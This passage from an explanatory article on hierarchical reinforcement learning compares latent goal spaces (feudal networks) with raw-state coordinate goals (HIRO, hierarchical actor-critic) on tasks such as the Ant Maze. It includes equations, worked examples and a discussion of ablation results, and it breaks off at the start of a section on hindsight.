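# Latent and raw-state goals in manager–worker reinforcement learning

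## What is a goal space?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits this job between levels that work on different timescales. In the two-level version, a manager sets a new short-term goal every few steps, and a worker picks the actions and earns reward for reaching the goal. The goal space is the set of goals the manager can choose from, together with a function that converts any situation into the same form as a goal so that the situation and the goal can be compared. Goals can be positions on a map, full descriptions of a robot's body, or neural-network vectors whose dimensions have no meaning assigned in advance.

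### The Ant Maze

One navigation task, the Ant Maze, recurs in this literature and shows the differences well. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) created it in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* by enlarging an older benchmark. A simulated four-legged robot, the ant, has to walk through a ⊃-shaped corridor 8 units wide. It starts at (0, 0) and must go east to (16, 0), north to (16, 16) and back west to the target at (0, 16). A straight line from start to target is 16 units long but runs through a wall, and the route along the middle of the corridor is 48 units. Each attempt, or episode, lasts 500 steps, and the ant succeeds if it is within 5 units of the target on the last step. Training uses random targets from all over the 24 × 24 square, while the test uses the target at (0, 16).

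The *state* is what the agent observes at one step. In the Ant Maze, it consists of the positions and velocities of the ant's torso and joints, the time step, and the target's location. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) uses a nearly identical maze, in which the state is 31 numbers. An *action* is the agent's response, here eight numbers that set the torques at the joints. A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number that in the Ant Maze is minus the straight-line distance to the target.

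The agent should maximise reward over the long run, so the definitions have to say how much the future counts. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the hierarchical field, give the standard form of the long-run total, or return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. The *value function* $v_\pi(s)$ is the average return an agent gets if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. A good estimate of this function lets an agent choose an action that gives little reward now but leads to more later.

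The Ant Maze requires many such steps. The reward is −16 at the start, drops to about −22.6 at the first corner, and returns to −16 only at the second corner, after 32 of the 48 units. An ant that walks north from the start raises its reward to about −12 and then is blocked by the wall. A single policy that Nachum and colleagues trained without a manager made almost no progress on this maze or two harder ones.

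### The manager–worker loop

With two policies, the process runs like this:

1. The manager reads the state $s_t$ and outputs a goal $g_t$.
2. For the next $c$ steps (the goal interval) the worker reads the current state and the goal, and outputs an action each time.
3. After each action the worker receives an *intrinsic reward*, which measures how well the new state fits the goal.
4. The environment pays out the task reward as before. The manager's reward for having chosen $g_t$ is the sum of the task reward over those $c$ steps, and it sets its next goal from $s_{t+c}$.

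For the manager, a goal is an action and the worker is part of the environment. If the manager sets a goal every $c = 10$ steps, it makes only 50 decisions in a 500-step episode, so distant rewards are discounted much less. Nachum and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 for both policies. At that rate, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its weight, while a reward 50 decisions away keeps about 60%. The worker's problem is also short, because it only has to reach the goal within $c$ steps and can ignore the rest of the maze.

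The same goal has different effects at different points in training. An untrained worker told to go to (8, 0) may fall over, while a trained one will walk there. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it makes the manager's old experience misleading.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

The practice of rewarding the two levels differently goes back to *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), in which Dayan and Hinton modelled a learning system on a feudal estate. Their agent had to find an unknown goal square in a grid maze. They repeatedly divided the grid into quarters, down to single squares, and assigned a manager to each region at each level. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy could order a move north, south, east or west into the neighbouring region, or a search for the goal inside the present one. The top manager could only order a search, and the lowest level could only move.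 Every level learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state, and the state included the command from above.

Their best-known rule is *reward hiding*, under which a manager rewards the level below only for carrying out its command. A worker gets its full reward for obeying a mistaken command, and nothing if it disobeys and happens to land on the goal square. The lower levels can therefore become good at getting around the maze before the agent has ever found the goal. Under a companion rule, *information hiding*, each manager sees the maze only at the resolution of its own commands, and workers have no access to the orders their manager has received.

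On a 32 × 32 maze, the feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because many of its early moves carried out no command. Later it reached the goal much faster, and a similar pattern appeared after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They had done little tuning and advised caution in reading the curves, so the size of the advantage is not very reliable. They also named two limits that are more lasting. A worker has to learn every command its manager might give, useful or not. The upper levels have a coarse view that omits details affecting the agent's future, and this can make the problem insoluble for them.

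*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey of the field, points out that people fixed the commands in this scheme, and the reward for each, before learning began. Dayan and Hinton suggested that a manager could instead record the states that followed from past behaviour and use those as goals. Most of the later systems have goals closer to that suggestion than to the five commands.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets et al., 2017) relaxes reward hiding by training the worker on a weighted sum of task reward and intrinsic reward. HIRO, which Nachum and colleagues tested on the Ant Maze, keeps reward hiding strict and trains the worker on the intrinsic reward alone.

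### Kinds of goal space

Once goals are vectors and no longer a short list of commands, the worker's reward needs a way to compare a goal with a state. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same four researchers who built HIRO, write this as a function

$$f: S \to \mathbb{R}^d$$

that turns each state into a vector of $d$ numbers. The manager picks its goal $g$ from the same $\mathbb{R}^d$. When the worker arrives in state $s'$, its reward is $-D(f(s'), g)$, where $D$ is some measure of distance. Choosing a goal space mostly comes down to choosing $f$.

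The simplest choice is $f(s) = s$, so that a goal is a complete observation. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) defines hierarchical actor-critic this way, with a goal space identical to the state space at every level. Taken literally, this definition would give the ant goals of 31 numbers, including a clock reading and the location of the target, neither of which the worker can influence.

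A designer can also keep some variables and drop the rest. Nachum and colleagues described HIRO as using observations "in their raw form" and as free of manual goal design, but for the ant they kept only the positional variables: location, height, orientation and joint angles, without the velocities. A still narrower goal space keeps only $x$ and $y$. All of these can be called raw-state goals, but it is a mistake to treat them as one thing. In a follow-up paper, Nachum and colleagues tested the whole observation and $x$ and $y$ alone as separate baselines. They called the second an "oracle" and described HIRO's original goal space as a type of oracle too, since somebody had already told the agent which variables matter.

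The remaining option is a latent goal space, where $f$ is a neural network and training determines what its outputs represent. Feudal networks use a latent goal space, and Nachum and colleagues trained a two-dimensional one on the Ant Maze.

Suppose the ant is at the start and the manager should send it east along the first stretch of corridor. The goal might look like this (the latent numbers are invented):

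| Goal space | Absolute goal | Directional goal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole observation | $x$ = 8, $y$ = 0, plus a value for height, orientation, every joint angle, every velocity and the rest of the 31 numbers | A direction in 31 dimensions, which mixes eastward movement with changes in posture and speed |
| Hand-chosen: location and posture | $x$ = 8, $y$ = 0, plus height, orientation and joint angles | A direction that mixes eastward movement with changes in posture |
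| Hand-chosen: bare position | (8, 0) | (1, 0), or "east" |
| Latent | (1.3, −0.7) | (0.6, −0.8) |

An absolute goal specifies a point to reach, while a directional goal specifies a direction of movement, whatever the distance. If the goal space is bare position and the ant moves from (0, 0) to (3, 1), its reward under the absolute goal (8, 0) is minus the remaining distance, about −5.1. If it had moved to (6, 2), the reward would have been about −2.8. Under the directional goal (1, 0), the reward is usually the cosine of the angle between the goal and the movement, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Both movements score 0.95, because (3, 1) and (6, 2) lie in the same direction from the start. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directional goals for their latent space, reasoning that a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably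 than it can reach an arbitrary point, and that the same direction can be useful in many places.

HIRO's manager outputs a desired change in state, such as (+8, 0) for the location. If the worker starts at (0, 0), its target is the point (8, 0), and its reward depends on its distance from that point. The offset therefore defines an absolute goal, though it is easy to mistake for a direction.

### Why the choice matters

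The goal space is the set of possible goals that the manager searches, by trial and error, to learn which ones lead to reward. HIRO's manager can set goals of up to 10 units of change in $x$ and in $y$. If those were its only two outputs, the search would be small. With 31 outputs it is much larger, and many of the combinations describe positions that an ant's body could not take. If the observation is an image, the manager has to produce a whole target image, as Nachum and colleagues note in the follow-up paper. A small space is easier to search, but the manager cannot set goals for anything that $f$ leaves out. A manager limited to $x$ and $y$ has no goal that means "turn around" or "get back on your feet".

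The same function also determines the worker's reward. Suppose the goal is a whole observation with the ant at (8, 0), and $D$ is the straight-line distance over all the numbers. If the ant reaches that position exactly but each of its eight joint velocities is off by 3, those errors alone put it about 8.5 from the goal. An ant that never left the start but matched everything else would be at a distance of 8 and would get a higher reward. Using only position as the goal avoids this problem because a person has decided that posture is irrelevant. In a latent space, the network determines which states are close together, so while it is still training, the same movement towards the same goal vector can produce different rewards at different times.

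So a change of $f$ alters two learning problems at once, which makes it hard to say why one goal space beats another. A recent experiment suggests that the form of a goal may matter little when it does neither job. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained agents on fixed datasets of maze navigation, with goals supplied from outside and no manager. They described each goal by its exact shortest-path distances from up to 256 landmarks, and compared this with a learned approximation. Over five tasks with one of their two algorithms, the exact description averaged 48% success and the learned one 51%. Corrupting the exact distances on a large ant maze, sometimes enough to reverse the order of faraway goals, changed average success by no more than 7.6 points. But adding features that describe the agent's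 *own* position raised success on that maze from 32% to 84% with the same algorithm.

In those experiments the goal was only an input to the policy. Its description did not affect the reward, and no manager had to choose it. The result therefore does not carry over directly to feudal networks or HIRO, where a manager chooses the goal and the worker's reward depends on how the goal is described. It is still a reason for caution when a manager–worker system improves after a change of goal space, because the improvement may have had little to do with a better description of the target.

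## How does a feudal network learn goal directions?

Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind designed the feudal network (FuN) for video games in which the agent sees only the screen. The input has no variable for the player's position, so the agent can't use coordinates as goals and must learn a goal space while it learns to play.

### From the screen to an action

At each step $t$, the network gets from an image to an action like this:

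1. A perception network, which the manager and worker share, turns the image $x_t$ into 256 numbers, $z_t$.
2. The manager passes $z_t$ through one more layer to get its latent state, $s_t$.
3. The manager's recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, reads $s_t$ and outputs a vector $\hat g_t$. Dividing this vector by its own length gives the goal, $g_t = \hat g_t / \lVert \hat g_t \rVert$. Every goal therefore has length 1 and specifies only a direction in the latent space.
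4. The network adds the current goal to the goals of the previous $c$ steps and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix $\phi$. The result is a vector of 16 numbers, $w_t = \phi\left(\sum_{i=t-c}^{t} g_i\right)$.
5. The worker's recurrent network reads $z_t$ and outputs a matrix $U_t$, with one row of 16 numbers for each available action.
6. Multiplying $U_t$ by $w_t$ gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: $\pi_t = \mathrm{softmax}(U_t w_t)$.

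FuN's manager outputs a new goal at every step, whereas the manager in the general manager–worker loop sets a goal and then waits $c$ steps. In FuN, $c$ controls how many recent goals the network adds up and how far ahead each goal applies. It is 10 in the experiments, so consecutive sums share ten of their eleven goals and the worker's instructions change gradually. With a small probability, the manager outputs a random goal instead, which makes it try new directions.

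The matrix $\phi$ in step 4 has no bias, the constant vector that most neural-network layers add after multiplying their input by a matrix. If it had one, training could shrink the matrix to zero and leave a constant $w$. The worker could then choose every action using $U_t$ alone, and the goals would have no effect. Without a bias, a zero matrix gives $w = 0$, so every action gets the same score and the agent acts at random.

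A small example shows how strongly the goal can steer the worker. Suppose $w$ had only two numbers, and the worker's rows were (−1, 0.5) for "left", (2, 0) for "right" and (0, 1) for "jump". With $w = (1, 0)$, the agent has an 84% chance of going right, an 11% chance of jumping and a 4% chance of going left. If the manager reverses its goals while the worker's matrix stays the same, $w$ becomes (−1, 0), and the agent has a 71% chance of going left and a less than 4% chance of going right.

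Vezhnevets and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the goal always influences the policy. If all the manager's goals shared a component, $\phi$ could pick it out and produce nearly the same $w$ every time. Leaving out the bias rules out the easiest way to ignore the manager, but the worker also needs a reason to follow the goals, which its intrinsic reward has to supply.

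### Why the worker's gradients stop short of the manager

Neural networks learn by following gradients, which show how to change each weight to raise some quantity. Every step from image to action in FuN is differentiable, so the whole network could be trained end to end. Gradients would pass back from the worker's output through $w_t$ into the manager, adjusting both to make rewarding actions more likely.

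Vezhnevets and colleagues decided against end-to-end training because the goals would lose their meaning. The goal $g_t$ would be an ordinary hidden signal that could take whatever values produced the right button presses. Nothing would connect the goal (1, 0) with movement in the direction (1, 0). They were also wary because systems like option-critic, an earlier method that learns several sub-policies end to end, tend to degenerate until either one sub-policy plays the whole game or the top level switches sub-policies at every step.

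In FuN, the worker's gradients train $\phi$ but do not reach the manager. The worker can therefore learn its own interpretation of the goals, but it cannot change them. The manager learns from the task reward alone which movements through the latent space tend to precede high returns.

### The manager's update

The manager changes its weights $\theta$ according to

$$\nabla g_t = A^M_t \, \nabla_\theta \, d_{\cos}\big(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\big), \qquad d_{\cos}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}.$$

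The difference $s_{t+c} - s_t$ is the change in the latent state over the $c$ steps after the manager set the goal, and $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine of the angle between that change and the goal. The factor $A^M_t = R_t - V^M_t$ is the *advantage*, which is the discounted return the agent got minus the return predicted by the critic, a separate part of the network. The update turns the goal towards the direction in which the latent state moved if the return was higher than predicted, and away from it if the return was lower.

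In a two-dimensional latent space, the manager might set the goal (1, 0). Ten steps later, the latent state has changed by (3, 1), which is about 18° off the goal, with a cosine of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95. If the advantage is 2, the learning rate is 0.1, and the manager's only adjustable weight is the angle of its goal, the update turns the goal by about 3.6° towards (3, 1). With an advantage of −2, it turns the goal by the same amount away from (3, 1).

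A latent change of (0.03, 0.01) also scores about 0.95 and leads to exactly the same update, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on distance. A change of (−0.03, −0.01) is just as small but scores about −0.95, so when the latent state barely moves, random jitter can determine whether the worker appears to have followed its goal.

FuN's update credits the movement that took place, whatever goal the manager set. Suppose the manager sets the goal "east", a half-trained worker goes north, and the score is higher than expected. An ordinary learning rule would make the manager more likely to set "east" again, because it chose that goal. FuN's rule turns the goal towards north instead. This should help early in training, when the worker follows goals poorly.

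The latent states also depend on the network's weights, so training could raise the cosine without improving play, by reshaping the latent space until every change pointed along the goal. To prevent this, Vezhnevets and colleagues treat $s_{t+c} - s_t$ as fixed when they compute the gradient. The latent layer still learns, because the manager's recurrent network uses $s_t$ to compute the goal. But no term in the update requires directions in the latent space to correspond to anything on the screen.

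The update also depends on the agent receiving some reward. If the agent never scores and the critic predicts zero, the advantage is zero and the goals do not improve. Klissarov and colleagues list this as a general weakness of feudal methods. They write that when task rewards are sparse, a poorly trained manager may set goals that do not help the worker progress.

### When the update is a true policy gradient

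A policy gradient changes a policy's weights in the direction that raises its expected return. The usual form multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the log probability of the chosen action. FuN's rule replaces the log probability with a cosine, which needs some justification.

Vezhnevets and colleagues treat the worker's $c$ steps as a single jump from $s_t$ to $s_{t+c}$. If $\mu$ is the manager's policy, and $p$ gives the probability of each landing point after the manager's choice, the correct gradient is

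$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_t - V(s_t))\, \nabla_\theta \log p(s_{t+c} \mid s_t, \mu(s_t, \theta))\big].$$

They call this the *transition policy gradient*; Klissarov and colleagues refer to FuN's rule as the directional policy gradient. Its attraction is that the manager can skip over everything the worker did in between. The difficulty is that nobody knows $p$, so they assume a form for it. The direction of movement follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions, with the goal at its centre:

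$$p(s_{t+c} \mid s_t, g_t) \propto e^{\,d_{\cos}(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t)}.$$

Under this assumption, movement straight along the goal is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as movement in the opposite direction. The logarithm of $p$ is the cosine plus a constant. The constant does not depend on where the goal points, so it disappears from the gradient, leaving FuN's update. The general distribution has a parameter for how tightly the directions cluster around the centre, but any fixed value would only multiply the update by a constant.

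The assumption is false at the start of training, when the worker's movements have little to do with the goal. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that it becomes more accurate over time, because the intrinsic reward trains the worker to move in the goal's direction. This is reasonable if the worker can move that way, but if a wall blocks it or the task reward favours a different direction, its movements will centre on some other direction. The derivation also assumes that the manager makes one choice for all $c$ steps, while the real manager issues a new goal at each step. The rule is therefore best seen as a heuristic, as Vezhnevets and colleagues call it, which would be exact under conditions that training only approaches.

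### The worker's reward

The worker's intrinsic reward uses the same cosine, but looking backwards:

$$r^I_t = \frac{d_{\cos}(s_t - s_{t-1},\, g_{t-1}) + \dots + d_{\cos}(s_t - s_{t-c},\, g_{t-c})}{c}.$$

For each of the last $c$ goals, the formula takes the movement since the manager set that goal, compares its direction with the goal's, and averages the results. Suppose $c = 3$, the goal has been (1, 0) throughout, and the latent state has gone from (0, 0) to (2, 0), then to (4, 1) and back to (3, 1). The movement over all three steps is (3, 1), which scores 0.95. Over the last two steps it is (1, 1), which scores 0.71, and over the last step it is (−1, 0), which scores −1. The average is 0.22. If the last step had gone forward to (5, 1), the average would have been 0.98. A single step backwards lowers the average sharply, even though the worker is still well ahead of where it started.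 With $c = 10$ the effect is milder, because the last step alone makes up only one of ten terms.

The worker learns from the task return plus $\alpha$ times the intrinsic return, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. It trains with advantage actor-critic, an ordinary policy gradient method, and has its own critic. The manager and worker can use different discount factors. In most of the Atari experiments the worker's was 0.95, so a reward 100 steps away kept about 0.6% of its weight. With a manager discount factor of 0.99, the same reward would keep about 37%.

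A manager that plans so far ahead needs a long memory, so its recurrent network is a variant of the LSTM (long short-term memory), a common design that stores information from earlier steps. Vezhnevets and colleagues divided this store into ten groups, each updated once every ten steps in rotation, and called the result a *dilated* LSTM. All the groups share the same weights, and the output pools the most recent results from all ten. In a training stretch of 400 steps, each group updates 40 times, so the gradients pass through 40 links instead of 400.

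### Scores on Atari and DeepMind Lab in 2017

The main baseline was an agent with no manager, an ordinary LSTM on top of the same kind of perception network, with about as many parameters as FuN. For each method, Vezhnevets and colleagues ran 100 experiments with randomly chosen settings and plotted the average score of the five agents that finished best. The curves show how well each method can do when tuning succeeds, but give little idea of how often it does.

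FuN's best-known result is on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with lethal traps and very few rewards. The LSTM baseline needed more than 300 million training steps to score 400 points, which requires taking a key and opening a door in the first room, and then made no further progress until about 900 million steps. FuN solved the room in under 200 million steps, went on to several others and scored up to 2,600 points. The team had widened its search over settings to get any progress from the LSTM at all, so a lack of tuning does not explain the LSTM's failure. But the LSTM used a discount factor of 0.99, while FuN's manager used 0.999, so some of the gap may come from the longer horizon alone.

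The comparison on ten other Atari games was fairer because it used discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 for both the LSTM and FuN's manager. FuN was far ahead on *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Amidar* and *Gravitar*, and on *Frostbite* its best version scored seven times as high as any other agent. Every LSTM agent failed completely on *Enduro*, a racing game in which the driver must accelerate and steer for a long time before scoring. All the agents did about equally well on *Hero* and *Space Invaders*.

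The LSTM won on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*. On the first two, the best agent was the LSTM with a discount factor of 0.95, which gives it a shorter horizon, and Vezhnevets and colleagues infer that these games reward quick reactions more than planning. That would fit the rest of the pattern, but it does not explain the LSTM's win on *Alien*, where the discount factor made no real difference.

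FuN also beat option-critic's published scores on three of four games, doubling the score on *Ms. Pac-Man*, more than tripling it on *Zaxxon* and multiplying it by over 20 on *Asterix*. The two tied on *Seaquest*. These gains are weaker evidence for the benefit of goals than they seem, because option-critic scored close to DQN, an older agent without a hierarchy, and the LSTM baseline in the FuN experiments was already much stronger than DQN.

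The DeepMind Lab experiments tested memory in a first-person 3D world. In the water maze, the agent has to find a hidden platform in a round pool, then find it again from new starting points. The T-maze has an object at each end, one worth +1 and the other −1, and the agent must remember which is which after each restart. A variant of the T-maze changes the length of the corridors. In the fourth task, the agent sees an object in one room and must choose the object in the next room that does not match it. It gains 10 points for a correct choice and loses 10 for a wrong one.

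FuN learned faster than the LSTM on these tasks and ended with higher rewards. The paths in the water maze give some idea why. FuN searched various places on its first attempt, and on later attempts it circled the pool at the platform's distance from the centre until it found the platform. The LSTM circled at roughly the same distance wherever the platform was, and seemed not to use its memory.

These scores and their baselines all date from 2017. They are evidence about what a manager added to a recurrent agent of that period, but they don't indicate how FuN would rank among current agents.

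### Which parts made the difference?

Vezhnevets and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of FuN one by one, a procedure known as ablation. Several of these tests bear directly on the goals:

| Change to FuN | Result |
|---|---|
| The worker's gradients train the manager, with no intrinsic reward | Much worse |
| An ordinary policy gradient trains the manager | Much worse |
| Goals are absolute points in the latent space | Much worse |
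| The worker learns from intrinsic reward alone | Worse than full FuN, better than the three changes above |
| The manager looks only one step ahead ($c = 1$) | Worse, but less so than with most other changes |
| The manager has an ordinary LSTM | Fails completely |

The first test supports keeping the worker's gradients away from the manager, but it also removes the intrinsic reward, so it cannot separate the two effects. The result for absolute goals is the main evidence for using directions. That result applies to points in a latent space that keeps shifting during training, so it does not show that absolute goals are also worse in fixed coordinates, such as HIRO's.

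Dayan and Hinton's strict rule, under which the worker never sees the task reward, was a fairly small handicap here. High values of $\alpha$ went with high scores on *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, but on other games the best value could be below 1.

The result for $c = 1$ is harder to reconcile with the usual explanation of FuN's success. If the benefit came mainly from goals set ten steps ahead, a manager with a one-step horizon should lose most of it. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that having two parts of the network learn the same game in different ways is itself helpful. The manager's memory matters too, since FuN's performance collapsed without the dilated LSTM. But memory can't explain all of the benefit, because an agent with a dilated LSTM and no manager generally did worse than both FuN and the ordinary LSTM.

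Another experiment tested whether the manager's knowledge is independent of the worker's controls. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action four times. The team took a FuN agent trained this way, multiplied $c$ and the dilation by four, adjusted the discounts, and continued training without repetition. In every game tested, this agent did better than a FuN agent trained from scratch, while the same kind of transfer helped the LSTM only on *Ms. Pac-Man*. Apparently a good direction in the latent space remains good when each action lasts a quarter as long. The team hoped this might extend to robots with different bodies, but that would be a much larger change than shortening each action.

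FuN has performed less well in other researchers' experiments. In 2018, Nachum and colleagues rebuilt most of its components inside HIRO and found that this version learned poorly on ant tasks. *HERAKLES* (2025) compared FuN with a system whose manager is a language model that picks goals such as "collect wood" from a list. The tests took place in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. FuN collected one piece of wood in 73% of attempts, against 92% for the language-model system. On collecting four pieces, a task neither system had practised, FuN's success rate fell to 8%, while the other system's was 91%.

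Part of that gap may be due to the language model rather than the goal space, since an agent with a language model and no hierarchy managed only 7% on the four-piece task. The agents in Crafter also trained for only 250,000 steps, while FuN took nearly 200 million to get out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

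## How do HIRO and hierarchical actor-critic use state coordinates as goals?

FuN has to learn its goal space because its only input is a picture of the screen. A simulated robot's sensors already report its position and joint angles, and in 2017 and 2018 two teams independently used these values as goals. Nachum and colleagues built HIRO (hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction), and Levy and colleagues built hierarchical actor-critic (HAC). Using coordinates keeps the goal space fixed throughout training, so the worker can begin learning at once. But the worker still changes as it learns, and the two systems differ mainly in how they keep that change from disrupting the manager's learning.

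### Goals as offsets in HIRO

HIRO's manager sets a goal every ten steps. The goal $g$ is a desired change in the observed coordinates, so an ant in state $s$ has its target at $s + g$. After a step that takes the ant to state $s'$, a fixed formula works out how much of the change remains:

$$h(s, g, s') = s + g - s'.$$

The worker's intrinsic reward is minus the length of that remainder:

$$r = -\lVert s + g - s' \rVert.$$

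Suppose the goal space is bare position, the ant stands at (0, 0), and the manager sets the goal (4, 3). The next three steps might go like this:

| Ant moves to | Remaining goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | −3.6 |
| (3, 1) | (1, 2) | −2.2 |
| (5, 3) | (−1, 0) | −1.0 |

On the third step the ant overshoots, so the goal now points back west. A directional goal would not reverse. The whole movement from (0, 0) to (5, 3) has a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with (4, 3), so the overshoot would barely reduce a reward like FuN's.

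If the goal stayed at (4, 3) while the ant moved from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the target would move from (5, 4) to (7, 4), and the ant could never reach it. The update keeps the target in one place while still giving it to the worker as an offset from the worker's position. A goal of "four units east" is therefore the same input anywhere in the maze, although the worker also receives its own coordinates and could learn to act differently in different places.

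One reviewer of Nachum and colleagues' paper asked what guarantees that a relative goal always makes sense. Subtracting coordinates works for position but can fail for a compass heading. If a robot at 350° turns 20° to the right, its heading becomes 10°, and plain subtraction gives a change of −340°. Anyone who applies the formula to a new robot has to check that subtraction correctly measures the change in each coordinate.

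This reward gives the worker useful information from the first step. An untrained ant that moves slightly towards the target earns a little more than one that moves away, even if neither gets near it and the manager has not yet learned anything about the maze.

### How HIRO reuses old experience

Unlike FuN, which learns *on-policy* from experience its current policies have just produced, HIRO learns *off-policy*. It stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it many times. Each of its two policies has a buffer of 200,000 entries and learns with TD3, a standard actor-critic method for continuous actions. In TD3, a critic estimates the value of each action, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimated values. Reusing experience let HIRO learn its tasks in a few million steps, which Nachum and colleagues equate with a few days of real time for a robot.

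Reusing old experience makes non-stationarity a bigger problem, because the buffer records what earlier versions of the worker did. Suppose an earlier worker was given the goal (8, 0) but moved by only (3, 1). If the worker can now walk 8 units east, that record no longer shows what happens when the manager sets that goal.

HIRO's remedy is to change the goal in the record. It looks for a goal $\tilde g$ that would make *today's* worker take the actions the old worker took. If the worker's policy is $\mu$, and random noise with a bell-curve distribution is added to its actions during training, the log probability of the old actions is, up to a constant factor and an added constant,

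$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \rVert_2^2.$$

The sum compares each stored action $a_i$ with the action today's worker would choose in the same state, and $h$ carries the candidate goal forward between steps. Searching all possible goals would be too slow, so HIRO scores ten candidates:

- the original goal
- the change that took place, $s_{t+c} - s_t$
- eight random goals from a bell curve centred on that change, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the manager's output range (5 units in $x$ and in $y$).

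Take a simplified robot with one motor and a goal interval of two steps, and suppose the stored actions are 0.8 and 0.6. All the numbers here are invented:

| Candidate goal | Today's worker would choose | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0), the original | 0.2, 0.1 | −0.305 |
| (3, 1), the change that took place | 0.5, 0.3 | −0.090 |
| (5, 2), a random candidate | 0.8, 0.5 | −0.005 |

HIRO would replace the manager's goal in the stored record with (5, 2). The ant did not travel that far, but the current worker still falls short of its goals, so giving it (5, 2) would now produce the old behaviour. HIRO would leave the rewards and the final state unchanged.

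This is only an approximation. There may be no goal that makes the current worker repeat the old actions, and ten candidates can easily miss a good one. Nachum and colleagues also tried importance weighting, which keeps the original goal and weights each record by how much more or less likely the current worker is to repeat the actions than the old worker was. This is unbiased in theory, but the weight is a product of one ratio per step, so ten ratios of 0.5 give a weight of about 0.001 and ten ratios of 1.5 give about 58. The estimates varied too widely to be useful. They also tried assuming that the worker roughly achieves its goals, much as FuN's update does, and this did no better than the ten candidates.

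### What HIRO's ablations found

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on Ant Maze and three other tasks. In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block to where it seals the route, so it has to go round to the left and push the block aside. In Ant Fall, the ant must push a block into a chasm and walk across it. In Ant Gather, the ant earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb.

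The best policy from each of ten training runs succeeded 99% of the time on average in Ant Maze, 92% in Ant Push and 66% in Ant Fall. Picking the best policy from each run inflates these figures somewhat, but they are still far above the results of the single policy without a manager, which made almost no progress.

Relabelling, the off-policy correction in HIRO's name, accounts for less of this success than the name suggests. Without it, the manager trained on its old records unchanged, and the system could still do quite well. Relabelling clearly helped only on Ant Push and Ant Fall. A second reviewer complained that the paper discussed the correction's benefit too little and relied on "various tricks" to make relabelling work.

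Nachum and colleagues also tried removing non-stationarity altogether by training the worker alone on random goals for 2 million steps, freezing it, and then training the manager. This version beat HIRO on Ant Gather, which they take as a sign that relabelling is still far from perfect. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks. They argue that different stages of those tasks need different skills, which a worker can develop only if it keeps learning as the ant reaches new places. For instance, random goals in the open would give an ant little practice at pushing a block.

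In a further test, the worker also learned from records in which random goals replaced the original ones. Learning was faster at first but soon levelled off. The team suspects that the worker was trying to learn to reach almost every possible goal, when it needed only the ones its manager would set.

None of these tests changes the coordinates in the goal, so they provide little evidence about whether positional goals are a good choice. That evidence comes from comparisons with other goal spaces, including the comparison with the version that used FuN's components and learned poorly on the ant tasks.

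HIRO's exploration can also be improved. In *SHIRO*, Watanabe, Strong and Eldar (2022) reimplemented HIRO and plotted where the ant finished its episodes. The ant kept returning to the area around its starting point before it learned to reach the target. When they gave the manager a bonus for varying its goals, the system began to succeed two to four times sooner on Ant Maze, Ant Push and Ant Fall. Adding the bonus to the manager worked better than adding it to the worker. They ran only three random seeds per method, but the result suggests that a manager may not try enough goals even when the goals are simple coordinates.

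### Several levels and a tolerance in HAC

HAC can have more than two levels. With three, the top level sets a goal for the middle level, which sets a nearer goal for the bottom level, which controls the joints. The middle level is therefore both a worker and a manager. Each level gets at most $H$ attempts to reach its goal before the level above chooses again. If $H = 10$ at all three levels, the agent can take up to 1,000 actions toward the task goal, while no level has to learn a sequence of more than ten decisions. A two-level agent would need an $H$ of about 32 to cover the same span. Levy and colleagues used $H = 10$ for three levels and generally 20 to 30 for two.

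A goal in HAC is a state to reach, whereas a goal in HIRO is a change in state. HAC also uses a different reward, giving a level 0 if it comes within a set tolerance of its goal and −1 otherwise. The best policy therefore reaches the goal in the fewest decisions. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a goal at (8, 0), an ant at (7, 0) gets −1, and so does an ant that has not left (0, 0). An untrained worker would almost never receive a 0, so HAC has to learn from failed attempts.

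Hierarchical actor-critic (HAC) builds on *hindsight experience replay*, which stores a failed attempt a second time, replacing the original goal with one the agent did reach. HAC extends this technique to a hierarchy and adds a second kind of hindsight for the managers.

### Hindsight on the toy robot

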